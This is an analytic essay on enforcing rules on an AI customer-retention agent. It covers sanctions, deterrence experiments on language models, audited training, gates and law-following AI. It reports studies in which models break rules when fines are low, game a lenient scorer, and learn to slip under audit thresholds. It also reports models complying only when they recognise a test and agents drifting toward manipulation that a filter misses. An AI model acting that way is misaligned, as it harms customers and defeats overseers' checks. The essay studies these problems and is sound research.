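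Beliefs can be corrected, but often only partly. In a 1975 experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard, students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received made-up scores. Even after learning this, those given high scores still thought they were better at the task. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers also explained how such impressions persist. A 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that misinformation still had a small average effect after a correction. The convalescent customer may likewise keep worrying about her fitness after the company admits that it had no figures. A good explanation will probably remove more of the worry than a one-line retraction.

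### How to find out how much is repairable

The company can estimate in advance how well it could reverse errors in records and payments. It could deliberately introduce errors into a copy of its database, let staff continue working for a day, and then measure how much it can restore and how much later work it loses. It could also use its accounts to calculate what share of mistaken refunds it recovers after a day, a week or a month.

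To find out whether false beliefs and injuries to dignity can be undone, the company would need to run experiments with customers. If the agent has already made a false claim, the company could randomly send some recipients a short correction and others a full explanation, then ask all of them a month later what they believe. It would need to compare their answers with those of similar customers who never saw the claim. If the agent has sent degrading messages, the company could compensate every victim at once and randomly choose who gets a personal apology immediately and who gets one two months later. Before the second group gets the apology, the company would ask both groups, as separate questions, how distressed they still are and whether they think the company respects them. If the apology improves only the second answer, it restores recognition but does not relieve the distress.

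Even rough results would be useful. The earlier comparison of losses assumed that the company could repair 80% of the harm from each violation it found. With the other figures for the open-textured constraint unchanged, adding the original gate to reviews saves money only if the company can repair less than about 21%. If refunds and corrections repaired half the harm of manipulation, but apologies and compensation repaired only a tenth of the harm of a degrading message, the company should use that gate for degrading messages and rely on reviews alone for manipulation.

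## Whom a sanction deters

Refunds and apologies deal with past harm, but a penalty is meant to change future behavior, so it has to reach someone who can respond to it. If the retention agent manipulates a customer, a regulator could fine the fitness company or the developer of the model behind the agent, and the company could try to sanction the agent itself.

### How large a penalty has to be

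The economist Gary Becker gave the standard analysis in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose a violation brings a gain of G, and the offender pays a penalty F if he gets caught, which happens with probability p. The penalty deters him if

p·F > G.

If the company makes $200 from each customer it manipulates and gets caught once in a hundred times, the penalty has to exceed $20,000.

A penalty can also make offenders bear the harm they do to others. If the harm is H and the probability of detection is p, the penalty has to be H/p, so a $1,000 harm detected once in a hundred times requires a $100,000 penalty. The larger penalty matters because some manipulation is accidental. A penalty just above $20,000 makes deliberate manipulation unprofitable but gives the company almost no reason to prevent accidental manipulation, since each violation it prevents saves about $200 in expected penalties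 and loses a $200 renewal. At $100,000, preventing a violation is worth $800 to the company.

Becker's condition fails when the offender can't pay the fine. The company with $3 million in the earlier data-leak example can expect to lose at most $30,000 if it has a 1% chance of getting caught, so no fine would deter it from selling its customers' health records for $100,000. If the chance of getting caught rose to 5%, the expected loss could reach $150,000, which is more than the company would make from the sale.

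Evidence about human offenders also favours raising the chance of detection. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. Most of the research he reviewed concerns ordinary crime and prison. A burglar may have little idea what sentence he faces, but a company's lawyers can look up the maximum fine, so companies may respond more to severity.

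Becker's formula treats each violation as carrying a separate chance of being caught, which fits burglary better than an agent that logs everything. Suppose a regulator has a 30% chance of discovering the company's false deadlines, and can then read the log and penalise every one of them. Each message then carries a 30% risk, so a penalty of $700 per message would outweigh the $200 gain. But the company would have a reason to stop keeping the log, so this works only if the law requires it to keep one.

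### What a sanction could do to an agent

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) translates human punishments into lower scores for an AI agent, restrictions on what it can do, and exclusion from the network where it deals with other agents. The retention company could retrain its agent, stop it from offering discounts, or withdraw it.

Taking away an agent's power to offer discounts prevents it from repeating the violation, but the agent may have the same habits if the company restores the power. Retraining can correct those habits. A sanction deters only if the agent avoids violations because it expects the sanction, so the agent must know about the threat and give some weight to avoiding the sanction.

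Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, doubt that a sanction after the event by itself deters an AI agent. A person learns the law, acts, suffers the consequences and adjusts, but when an agent breaks the law, the liability falls on a person or company and the agent carries on. Developers do not systematically retrain models on the legal consequences of the models' actions in use, so a later sanction has "no demonstrated effect" on the agent's next act.

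Their proposed remedy is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would tie every agent to a responsible person or company through a public registration. Software would check each act against the agent's written authority and block any act outside it. After a violation, the system could narrow the agent's standing, meaning what it may do in its next dealings, and eventually revoke its authority. If the retention agent invented a deadline, it might lose the power to mention discounts but still answer questions about opening hours. Revoking an agent's authority would also revoke that of any copies it had made, because their credentials would derive from its own. The software could tighten an agent's limits automatically, but a person would have to approve any loosening.

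Blycha and colleagues accept that nobody knows whether agents change their conduct after such consequences, or after disapproval from other agents. Their system does not depend on agents changing, since an agent without authority can't act through the controlled channels whether or not it has learned anything. A copy run on unregistered hardware would escape these controls, except where registered parties refused to deal with it. Simulations had begun when the paper appeared, but it includes no results.

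### Agents that know about the penalty

Experiments suggest that announcing a fine changes how some agents behave, though not always in the intended direction. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve language models to recommend a vendor for toner cartridges. An environmental rule required purchases over $1,000 to come from certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200, while an uncertified one offered better quality and faster delivery for $2,800. They varied the wording of the rule and the size of the fine, with 25 runs of each combination. For six of the models, the table gives the share of recommendations that obeyed the rule.

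| Model | Strict rule, no fine | Strict rule, small fine | Neutrally worded rule, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |

The small fine was $2,400, the same amount the buyer saved by breaking the rule, and the agent's instructions described an audit as unlikely, so breaking the rule was profitable by Becker's condition. When the fine rose to $7,200 and an audit became likely, Gemini's compliance returned to 100%. A cost-minimising buyer would behave in roughly this way, except that it would also have broken the rule when there was no fine. Mentioning a weak penalty seems to have turned the fine into a price for breaking the rule. In 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported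 the same effect in Israeli day-care centres, where more parents came late after the centres introduced a small fine for late pick-ups.

Okamoto and colleagues overstate their result when they write that penalty information reduced compliance substantially across all the models. Under the strict rule, the small fine made no difference to five of the twelve models, and with at most 25 runs per combination, some of the smaller drops could be chance. The models were also always told about the small fine and the low chance of an audit together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

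News about enforcement elsewhere had a large effect. With the neutrally worded rule and weak enforcement, Grok obeyed 8% of the time, but this rose to 92% when it learned that a peer company had paid a fine. Gemini rose from 12% to 80%. The retention company could easily try this by putting recent rulings into its agent's instructions. The rulings should be real, because a false report of a fine would be a poor way to teach the agent honesty.

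In this experiment the buyer's employer would have paid the fine, and the agents treated it as a cost to the company. The results therefore show that a sanction on a company can influence its agent, but not that an agent minds being punished. The rule was also clear, since each vendor either had the certificate or did not, whereas a retention agent would first have to recognise that its message was manipulative.

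Agents seem less responsive when they lose points themselves. In the game studied in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players decide over ten rounds how much to contribute to a common pot, and in one version they can punish each other. The option to punish raises humans' contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the language models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the model's size.

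*Institutional AI* (2026) gave simulated firms run by language models a running account of their penalties and told them how to regain good standing. In one notice, a firm run by GPT-5 Mini had paid more than $3,000 and still had no clean rounds. In another, a firm run by Gemini 2.5 Flash had recovered its standing. Two notices can't show how often penalties worked, but they show what an agent would need to know before a sanction could deter it: what it did wrong, how much that cost and how to avoid further penalties.

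When detection is poor, an agent that calculates well can commit some violations without being sanctioned. A reputation system has to forgive a few complaints because some are false, so a dishonest seller can tell a few lies without penalty. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), the harm done by an ideally calculating liar rose from 0.023 to 0.088 on the study's scale when the chance of detecting a lie fell to 30%. Language models told to exploit this tolerance did worse than the ideal liar because they lied too much and lost their reputations, though more capable models might calculate better.

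### Penalties during training

A penalty applied during an agent's training changes the model directly. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used such penalties to compare the effect of certainty with that of severity. They trained small models, with one to two billion parameters, to earn high scores from an automatic scorer, which a model could do without giving good answers. They then audited some answers with a more accurate scorer and fined the model if the original score was far too high.

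Becker's theory predicts that auditing 2% of a model's answers during training would deter as well as auditing 20% with a fine one-tenth as large, because the expected fine is the same. But Wang and colleagues found that frequent mild audits produced better answers, while rare severe ones were barely better than no audits. Raising the audit rate tenfold increased the model's win rate in comparisons judged by other AI models by about four percentage points.

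The cause is probably different from the one behind Nagin's similar finding, because a model in training doesn't worry about getting caught. At 512 answers per training step, a 2% audit checks about 10 answers and a 20% audit about 102, so the 20% audit gives a much less erratic training signal. Audits in this experiment also replaced the generous score with the accurate one, so frequent audits gave the model more accurate feedback even though the expected fine stayed the same. This could explain part of their advantage.

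The retention company could apply the result by training its agent with many small corrections instead of a few huge penalties. It should randomly select some of the messages it checks. When audits targeted answers above a fixed suspicion threshold, Wang and colleagues saw a small build-up of answers just below it, an early sign that the models were learning to avoid the audit.

### Companies that run or build agents

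Even if an AI agent can't respond to the threat of a penalty, the company running it can, for example by installing a gate. In the earlier open-textured example, the gate's false blocks cost about $936 per violation stopped, so the company will install it if the expected penalty per violation is higher. With a 30% chance of getting caught, a penalty above about $3,120 would be enough. For the clear rule, false blocks cost only about $62 per violation stopped, so a penalty above about $210 would be enough. Ex post sanctions can therefore lead companies to adopt ex ante blocking, most easily when the gate is more accurate.

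The company may still build a gate that blocks too much or too little. A penalty for violations the gate misses gives the company one more reason to make it too strict. If regulators reduce the penalty for any company that has a gate, the company may buy a cheap one that misses nearly everything, so regulators should base any reduction on the gate's measured miss rate.

Penalties can also discourage companies from looking for their own violations. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Kaplow and Shavell showed in 1994 that companies will keep reporting their violations if the penalty for confessing is no more than the penalty they could expect if they kept quiet. If a hidden violation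 carries a 1% chance of a $100,000 penalty, the penalty for a reported one should be at most $1,000. Reporting also gets an affected customer a remedy sooner.

The fitness company can restrict its agent but may be unable to change the underlying model. Only the developer can do that, and it will have little reason to if its customers bear all the liability. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a problem of many hands, because several companies contribute to what an agent does and each knows only part of it. The company could ask the developer to share its losses by contract, though a small gym chain has little bargaining power. Developers do expect some claims. Blycha and colleagues quote Anthropic's November 2026 filing for its share offering, which warns investors of possible claims "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

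### The law in December 2026

European law sets large fines for manipulation but gives victims less help. Article 99 of the AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the ban on manipulation. The limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A small fitness company with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined at most €1.4 million. The ban has applied since February 2025. Most of the Act's other duties cover only high-risk systems, and a retention agent might not count as one. Legislators have postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

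The fitness company's false deadlines would also break an older rule, the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which bans traders from falsely stating that an offer will be available only for a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision. A regulator who relied on the directive would not have to prove significant harm.

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. A court assessing a defect must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. It would not compensate the customer for an unwanted renewal, which is a purely economic loss, or for a privacy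 violation alone. It might compensate her if the message frightened her into exercising too soon and she injured herself.

A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to prove that someone's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, which left those claims to national law.

American states mostly use general consumer law, with some additions. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A Texas law that took effect the same month bans AI systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation the company can't cure. Neither the false deadline nor the remark about regaining fitness would fall under the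 Texas ban.

Courts have begun to decide who is liable for what an AI system does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to pay a misled passenger about C$812. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US federal judge allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that the supplier of an AI hiring tool had acted as an employer's agent, which could make developers liable too.

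California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging inadequate safeguards. The state claims that the July attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026). It wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, court orders, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

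If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. But the penalty can be much larger if the court counts each message as a violation. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on a count of individual misleading communications. If the fitness company's retention agent sent 20 manipulative messages a day for a year, the company would owe $18.25 million at $2,500 per message.

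As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have penalised anyone specifically for manipulation by an AI system. The closest cases are suits that eight states filed against OpenAI on 14 October. The states allege that ChatGPT's agreeable design encourages users to trust it and can reinforce dangerous beliefs (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). They still have to prove these claims (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). They did not wait for federal AI rules (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026).

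However, companies have paid heavily for manipulation by ordinary software. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the US Federal Trade Commission's claims that it had enrolled customers in Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. A retention agent does much the same job as Amazon's cancellation screens, so the absence of AI cases may not protect its owner.

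### Building obedience into the agent

A software agent lacks one reason a human employee may have for refusing an illegal order, the fear of prison. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would therefore require agents in high-stakes settings to have a strong motivation to obey the law from the start. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that will break the law for its principal (the person or body it serves). They are especially worried about governments using such agents, because immunity often protects officials and the state from liability afterwards.

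The law would place duties directly on the agent without giving it the rights of a person. Developers would not have to translate each statute into code, since current models can interpret open-textured laws with some reliability. If a manager told the retention agent to invent a deadline, it would refuse because consumer law forbids that. O'Keefe and colleagues see these duties as a complement to making principals liable. The company's own bans on manipulation and degrading treatment go further than the law, so a law-following agent could still violate them.

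*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) accepts the legal part of the proposal, that the law could penalize an AI agent that isn't a legal person. Spanish law already lets authorities fine entities without legal personality, such as investment funds. An agent could similarly have its own pool of money or prepaid computing time to cover fines, and regulators could revoke its licence to use computing power. Such a fund would make it easier to compensate victims, but it would deter the agent only if the agent cared about keeping it.

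Her main technical objection is that developers can't yet ensure that an agent obeys the law when nobody is checking. Experiments have shown models behaving well because they recognised a test, which she calls "performative compliance". She also argues that an agent trained on the letter of the law will look for the nearest tactic that the wording permits. If it is forbidden to invent a deadline, for example, it might write that most members decide this week. An agent trained on the law's spirit has to work out what the law is for, which brings back the disagreements about values that the proposal was supposed to avoid.

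Hernandez Delgado is right that legal text doesn't make alignment easier, but her objection applies to sanctions as well, because an agent that hides its violations is also less likely to be caught. Built-in obedience can help even if it is imperfect. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, some models followed the rule at every level of fine, including none. But when a user claimed that a purchase was urgent, no model obeyed the neutrally worded, weakly enforced rule more than 9% of the time. An explicit instruction to follow the law whatever the user asked restored Qwen's compliance to 100%, but brought GPT-OSS's only to 45% and left DeepSeek's at zero. The retention company would have to test its own model before relying on it to obey the law.

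### What would settle the question

The retention company could run copies of its agent on simulated customers and randomly assign each copy to a treatment. One group would learn of a penalty in advance. A second would be penalised for a violation and keep a record of it, a third would temporarily lose the power to offer discounts, and a fourth would undergo retraining. A control group would receive no treatment.

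The sanction disabled the agent if violations fell only while the power was missing. It corrected the agent if violations stayed low after the power returned, in situations unlike the one that led to the sanction. It deterred the agent if violations fell when the announced chance of detection went up, and rose again when the agent believed nobody was watching. Distinguishing a 10% violation rate from a 5% rate with reasonable confidence would take about 430 conversations per group. The company should repeat the test when it changes models, since the models in the purchasing experiment differed so much.

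To test whether sanctions deter companies, researchers could compare similar deployers in places that introduce larger penalties or stricter reporting at different times. They would have to measure the gates' miss rates and false-block rates, because a count of installed gates would include those that companies bought for show. They should also check when improvements began. OpenAI promised stronger controls on its agents after the Hugging Face attack but before California sued, so it may have expected a penalty, or the embarrassment may have been enough.

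## What each method does to the constraint over time

The ban on manipulation will probably outlast the gate, the retention agent's current model and most of the staff. Over several years, enforcement can change how people at the company interpret the ban, as well as how often the agent breaks it. A gate can lead them to treat the ban as covering only what its software detects, and a complaints panel that seldom rules can lead them to gradually disregard it.

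### How a test replaces a norm

No program can directly check whether a message is manipulative, so the gate uses a substitute test that a computer can always decide, such as whether the message scores above 0.8 on a classifier. The test may agree with the ban on most messages when the company installs the gate, but the agent's messages then change in response to the test.

The agent doesn't have to plan this. Suppose the company retrains it every quarter on messages that passed the gate and won a renewal. The gate catches 90% of the agent's crude manipulative drafts but only 10% of its subtle ones. If 37.5% of the manipulative drafts are crude at first, the gate misses 60% overall, as in the earlier open-textured example. Each retraining makes the agent's manipulative drafts more like the ones that passed.

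| | Crude share of manipulative drafts | Miss rate | Blocks per 100 manipulative drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 37.5% | 60% | 40 |
| After one retraining | 6.3% | 85% | 15 |
| After two | 0.7% | 89% | 11 |

If the agent writes as many manipulative drafts as before, customers now receive almost 50% more of them, although the gate hasn't changed. Blocks have fallen by nearly three-quarters, so a manager who watches only the blocks will think the agent has become more honest.

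The company can slow this drift by training the agent on the panel's rulings instead of the gate's decisions. But the agent still sees refusals as it works and rewrites its drafts in response, and the staff who write its instructions learn what passes. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents repeatedly find shortcuts that seem to reach a goal while departing from it. He expects the same problem to affect any measurement of whether an agent feels bound by a law or merely behaves as if it did.

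An agent can also exploit a panel's rulings, but the panel gives reasons for them. If the panel ruled against an invented deadline because the deadline rushed a worried customer, it can apply the same reason to an invented shortage of places. A classifier trained on invented deadlines may need new examples before it catches an invented shortage.

### A clear rule that changed

Even a clear written rule can change when software enforces it. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) traces Major League Baseball's seven years of work on automated calls. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an invisible box over home plate, and a ball otherwise. The rulebook defines the box precisely, but the league's software enforces a different one.

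| | Rulebook | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Midway between the batter's shoulders and the top of his pants, in his batting stance | 53.5% of his standing height |
| Bottom | Just below his kneecap, in his batting stance | 27% of his standing height |
| Shape | A three-dimensional box over the plate | A flat plane at the plate's midpoint |

The league switched from using a batter's stance to using height to set the strike zone because its cameras could not measure stance reliably. It then tested zones with tops between 51% and 56% of a batter's height and tracked strikeouts and walks, because fans wanted more action.

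Some curveballs drop so steeply that they clip the box only briefly. These pitches are strikes under the rulebook, but umpires usually call them balls, and players complained when the software called them strikes. The league therefore flattened the box and moved it back from the front of the plate so that the software would call fewer of these pitches strikes.

Under the system the league adopted for the 2026 season, umpires still make every call and teams can appeal to the software. In a 2024 league survey, only 8% of players and coaches and 23% of fans wanted the software to make every call.

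Wang and colleagues go too far when they conclude, as a general claim, that an enforcement technology is the rule itself, not an approximation of it. The claim does fit a player's experience, since the software's call is final on appeal. But Hart distinguished an ordinary game with an official scorer from a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is whatever the scorer decides. The league spent seven years correcting its software, which makes sense only if officials had some idea of a good call that didn't come from the software. On curveballs, they brought the software closer to long-standing practice than the rulebook was, so they were choosing which version of the rule to preserve.

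The study documents these choices well. It is weaker on how the choices affected the game, because its formal interviews were with seven league officials and eleven fans, and it ended before the first full season.

A gate for the ban on degrading treatment would come under similar pressures, but without the checks baseball has: a written strike zone to compare the software with, public data on every pitch, and players who complain on the spot. Nobody can measure how close a message is to being degrading, so the builders would have to pick something they can measure, such as insults or a hostile tone. Their test would pass a polite screen that makes a customer type "I am giving up on my goals" before she can cancel, and it might block a joke she had invited.

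The company might also adjust the gate to increase revenue, much as the league adjusted the strike zone to increase action. To guard against this, it should write down why it bans degrading treatment and have customers check the gate against those reasons every year.

### Blocks that leave no evidence

The company can see what happens after it sends a message, but not what would have happened if it had sent a message it blocked. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017. The usual example is bail, where the court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases him.

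A gate's mistakes can become permanent because blocking an action also prevents any evidence that the action would have been welcome. Suppose one customer complains about a message that mentioned her surgery, and the engineers make the gate block all such messages. Some of them would have been kind and useful, such as an offer to freeze a membership during recovery. But the agent can no longer send them, so the company will never receive a grateful reply that might lead the engineers to relax the block. Complaints about missed violations already push engineers towards strictness, and the lack of this evidence adds to that pressure.

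Appeals can correct some false blocks. Since customers often don't know about a block, the company may have to let the agent appeal for them.

A sensible way to limit such appeals is baseball's rule that a team can challenge calls until it has been wrong twice, which encourages teams to save their challenges for clear mistakes. In 2024, teams in the top minor league challenged roughly 1% of pitches. The open-textured gate in the earlier example blocks 1,505 messages a day, so if the agent challenged 1% of them, reviewers would get 15 cases a day, costing about $750. As with auto mode's classifier, the reviewers should not see the agent's arguments.

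Reviewers can also read a random sample of blocked drafts without sending them. This will reveal obvious mistakes, such as a blocked message about a deadline that was real, but it can't show how customers would have reacted.

To learn that, the company has to let some blocked messages through. The payments company Stripe has described doing this by approving a small random share of the card payments that its fraud model would have refused. If the retention company released 2% of its blocked messages, it would send about 30 more a day. Only eight of the 1,505 messages it blocks each day are violations, so an extra manipulative message would go out about once every six days. Releasing these messages would cause an average of $160 of harm a day, before any repair, and recover about $150 a day in lost business.

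Careful rulings on the 30 messages would cost much more, at $1,500 a day, but the company could stop after ten days. The total of $15,000 would be good value. If reviewers found two violations among the 300 released messages, the company could be fairly sure that fewer than 2.4% of the gate's blocks were correct.

This experiment is acceptable only when the stakes are low and the company can repair most of the harm. The company should never release a blocked transfer of health data to see what happens. For those blocks, it has to rely on appeals and on reading the drafts, so it will know less about its mistakes.

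### The argument against perfect enforcement

Some legal scholars think that making a law impossible to break can harm the law. Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, worried about devices that their makers can control remotely. Greater power to enforce a law also makes it easier to enforce mistakes about it. For example, a US-sponsored service that helped Iranians get around their government's censorship also tried to filter out pornography, and it blocked every web address containing "ass", including usembassy.state.gov.

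Zittrain also defends what the legal scholar Tim Wu calls tolerated uses. A copyright owner who finds a clip of her film online may not know whether it hurts sales or advertises the film. If she can wait and see, she may decide she likes it. Film companies at first opposed the video recorder, but later earned substantial revenue from video rentals. If software had prevented all copying, they could not have decided for themselves whether to allow it.

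Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, examines government measures that aim to prevent a crime entirely, such as a car that won't start for a drunk driver. He calls them impossibility structures. Ordinary law tells people that they shouldn't do something, while these measures make sure that they can't. He gives several reasons for caution:

- Breaking a law is sometimes right, as when someone speeds to get an injured person to hospital.
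- People often challenge unjust laws by breaking them. The US Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage after the state had convicted Mildred and Richard Loving.
- Trials let the public see a law at work and object to it. If a device quietly removes an option, people may not know that the government is responsible, and the law may stop changing with public opinion.
- Punishment teaches people that an act is wrong. The better a device prevents the act, the fewer chances there are to teach this.

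Both writers accept that the argument has limits. Zittrain thinks murder would be a good candidate for prevention by design, because few people would choose to tolerate one. He also lists leaked medical records among the things it would be ideal to erase completely. By his reasoning, the fitness company should make disclosing health data as close to impossible as it can.

Enforcement after the fact can also be too perfect. Kolt imagines AI agents that discover and penalise even the most minor offences. Someone who wanted to challenge a law might then be penalised before her challenge could be heard. These writers object to complete enforcement, whether it comes before or after the act. An AI reviewer that reads all 10,000 of the retention agent's daily actions raises some of the same concerns as a gate.

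The three writers argue from principle and from well-chosen cases. None of them measures how often lawbreaking improves a law, or weighs those improvements against the harm that complete enforcement would prevent.

### When the offender is software

As with prior restraint, much of the argument is weaker when the enforcer is stopping a program instead of a person. The company doesn't owe its retention agent a chance to develop a conscience. Unlike the Lovings, the agent can also challenge a constraint without breaking it. It can send the panel a draft and an objection, and the company can change the constraint the same day.

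Justified breach still matters, because a customer suffers when the agent can't do the right thing. Suppose the company has charged her twice for a family plan, taking $1,400 she needs for rent on Saturday, and no manager is on duty to approve a refund above $500. A human clerk might issue the refund anyway and explain on Monday, but the gate prevents the agent from doing the same.

The company could let the agent override the limit in an emergency. Rich warns that any exception invites abuse, and an agent designed to please customers may classify too many cases as emergencies. Keeping a manager on call would be safer. If that is too expensive, the company could allow a few overrides a week and review every one, since it can usually recover a mistaken refund.

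Rich also describes two side effects of barriers that apply to software. When people know that a barrier will stop them from breaking the law, even an innocent person can rely on it and act carelessly, so a failed attempt no longer shows bad intent. The retention team might stop asking whether its offers are honest because it expects the gate to catch any that aren't. And when a barrier prevents most offences, the police may turn to other crimes, which leaves the most determined offenders safe. A company that dismisses its auditors after buying a gate makes the same mistake, because the violations that get past the gate are the ones it most needs auditors to find.

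The full argument applies again when a gate restrains people through their agents. Suppose a government required every personal AI agent to refuse to help organise an unauthorised protest. Someone who relied on her agent to write messages, book transport and make payments would find it much harder to dissent, and might never learn why the agent had refused. Kolt worries that companies and authoritarian governments could use their control over agents in this way.

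### What upload filters have shown

Online platforms have the longest experience with using ex ante blocking to enforce rules that depend on context. EU copyright law, for example, allows people to quote, criticise and parody other people's work, but software can recognise a twenty-second clip of a song much more easily than it can recognise a parody of the song.

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they make their best efforts to keep out works that the copyright owners have identified. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the main parts of this duty. In April 2022, in case C-401/19, the court refused, but it read the duty narrowly. It accepted that large platforms would in practice have to filter uploads automatically, and that this restricts freedom of expression. The court held that a filter would violate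 that freedom if it couldn't adequately tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones, and that platforms don't have to block an upload if they would need to assess independently whether it is lawful. Filters may therefore block the clear cases, and users must be able to complain and have a person review a block.

Germany's 2021 copyright law for online platforms presumes that certain uploads are lawful if they use less than half of someone else's work, combine it with other material, and include no more than 15 seconds of film or sound. These uploads normally stay online while the platform considers any complaint. This protects many parodies from filters, but users may come to believe, wrongly, that the law forbids parodies that use 16 seconds of a film.

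A low number of appeals reveals little about how often a system is wrong, as YouTube's Content ID illustrates. Content ID compares uploads with files supplied by copyright owners and makes a claim when it finds a match. YouTube reported more than 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them, about 0.5%, and won 60% of those disputes, so about 2.2 million claims failed, or 0.3% of the total.

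Uploaders didn't dispute the other 99.5% of claims, so nobody ruled on them. Some uploaders presumably accepted a correct claim, while others may have feared a penalty or not known their rights. The error rate was 0.3% if every undisputed claim was correct, and 60% if undisputed claims were wrong as often as disputed ones. The true rate is probably much closer to 0.3%, because people have more reason to dispute a bad claim, but we can't tell from the data how close. Most claims send advertising money to the owner instead of blocking the video. An uploader can also win a dispute simply because the owner doesn't reply. By 2024, claims had grown to about 2.2 billion a year, and uploaders still disputed fewer than 1%.

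A gate can make more mistakes when people check fewer of its decisions. In 2020, the pandemic kept many of YouTube's moderators away from work, so YouTube let software remove more videos without human review and accepted that this would mean more mistakes. Removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second. Appeals roughly doubled to about 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from about 25% to about 50%. YouTube brought back more human review later that year.

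In January 2025, Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals might be mistakes. It stopped using software to search for less serious violations and began waiting for users to report them. In the next quarter, it reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08%. The drop in mistakes looks worth the small rise in harassment, but Meta measured both itself, and it had also relaxed some of its rules, so part of the improvement may come from forbidding less.

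### Rulings that nobody makes

Judging violations afterwards keeps a norm's meaning current only if people bring cases and judges publish their reasons. Such cases can become scarce. The legal scholar Marc Galanter found that trials resolved 11.5% of US federal civil cases in 1962 but only 1.8% in 2002. Judges still publish many decisions without a trial, so the loss of precedent is smaller than the fall in trials, but cases that settle usually produce no ruling.

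Settlements can also make the published rulings unrepresentative. Galanter argued in 1974 that organisations that are frequently in court will settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones that could produce a helpful precedent. Suppose the fitness company receives 240 complaints a year, of which 144 are justified. It offers those 144 customers a refund and $50, and they all accept. The panel then hears the other 96 complaints and correctly rejects every one. The published rulings will contain 96 examples of permitted messages and none of manipulation.

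Every customer in this example got a fair result, but the ban has lost most of its content. The company could prevent this by having the panel rule on a random sample of settled complaints and publish its reasons without the customers' names. The customers would keep their money whatever the panel decided.

Violations that people notice and ignore can weaken a norm too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers found damage to rubber seals that the design did not allow for. As the shuttle kept returning safely, they came to accept the damage as normal. In January 1986, a seal failed and seven people died. At the fitness company, an auditor might let "only a few places left" pass in January because the harm seems small. By December, new reviewers may think such claims are allowed.

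This kind of tolerance differs from the kind that Zittrain defends. A copyright owner who leaves a clip online knows about it, bears the loss herself and can change her mind. A company that overlooks the manipulation of a customer is tolerating harm to someone else. The customer usually doesn't know what happened, so no one can tell from her silence whether she minds.

### What long-run evidence would decide

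To find out which danger is greater, the company would have to track the ban for several years. It could randomly assign its regional teams to use a gate, reviews or both, and keep those assignments for at least two years and several changes of model. At the start, outsiders would judge about 300 messages without seeing any decisions by the gate or the panel. Each year, staff from every team and a new group of outsiders would judge the same messages, along with some new ones.

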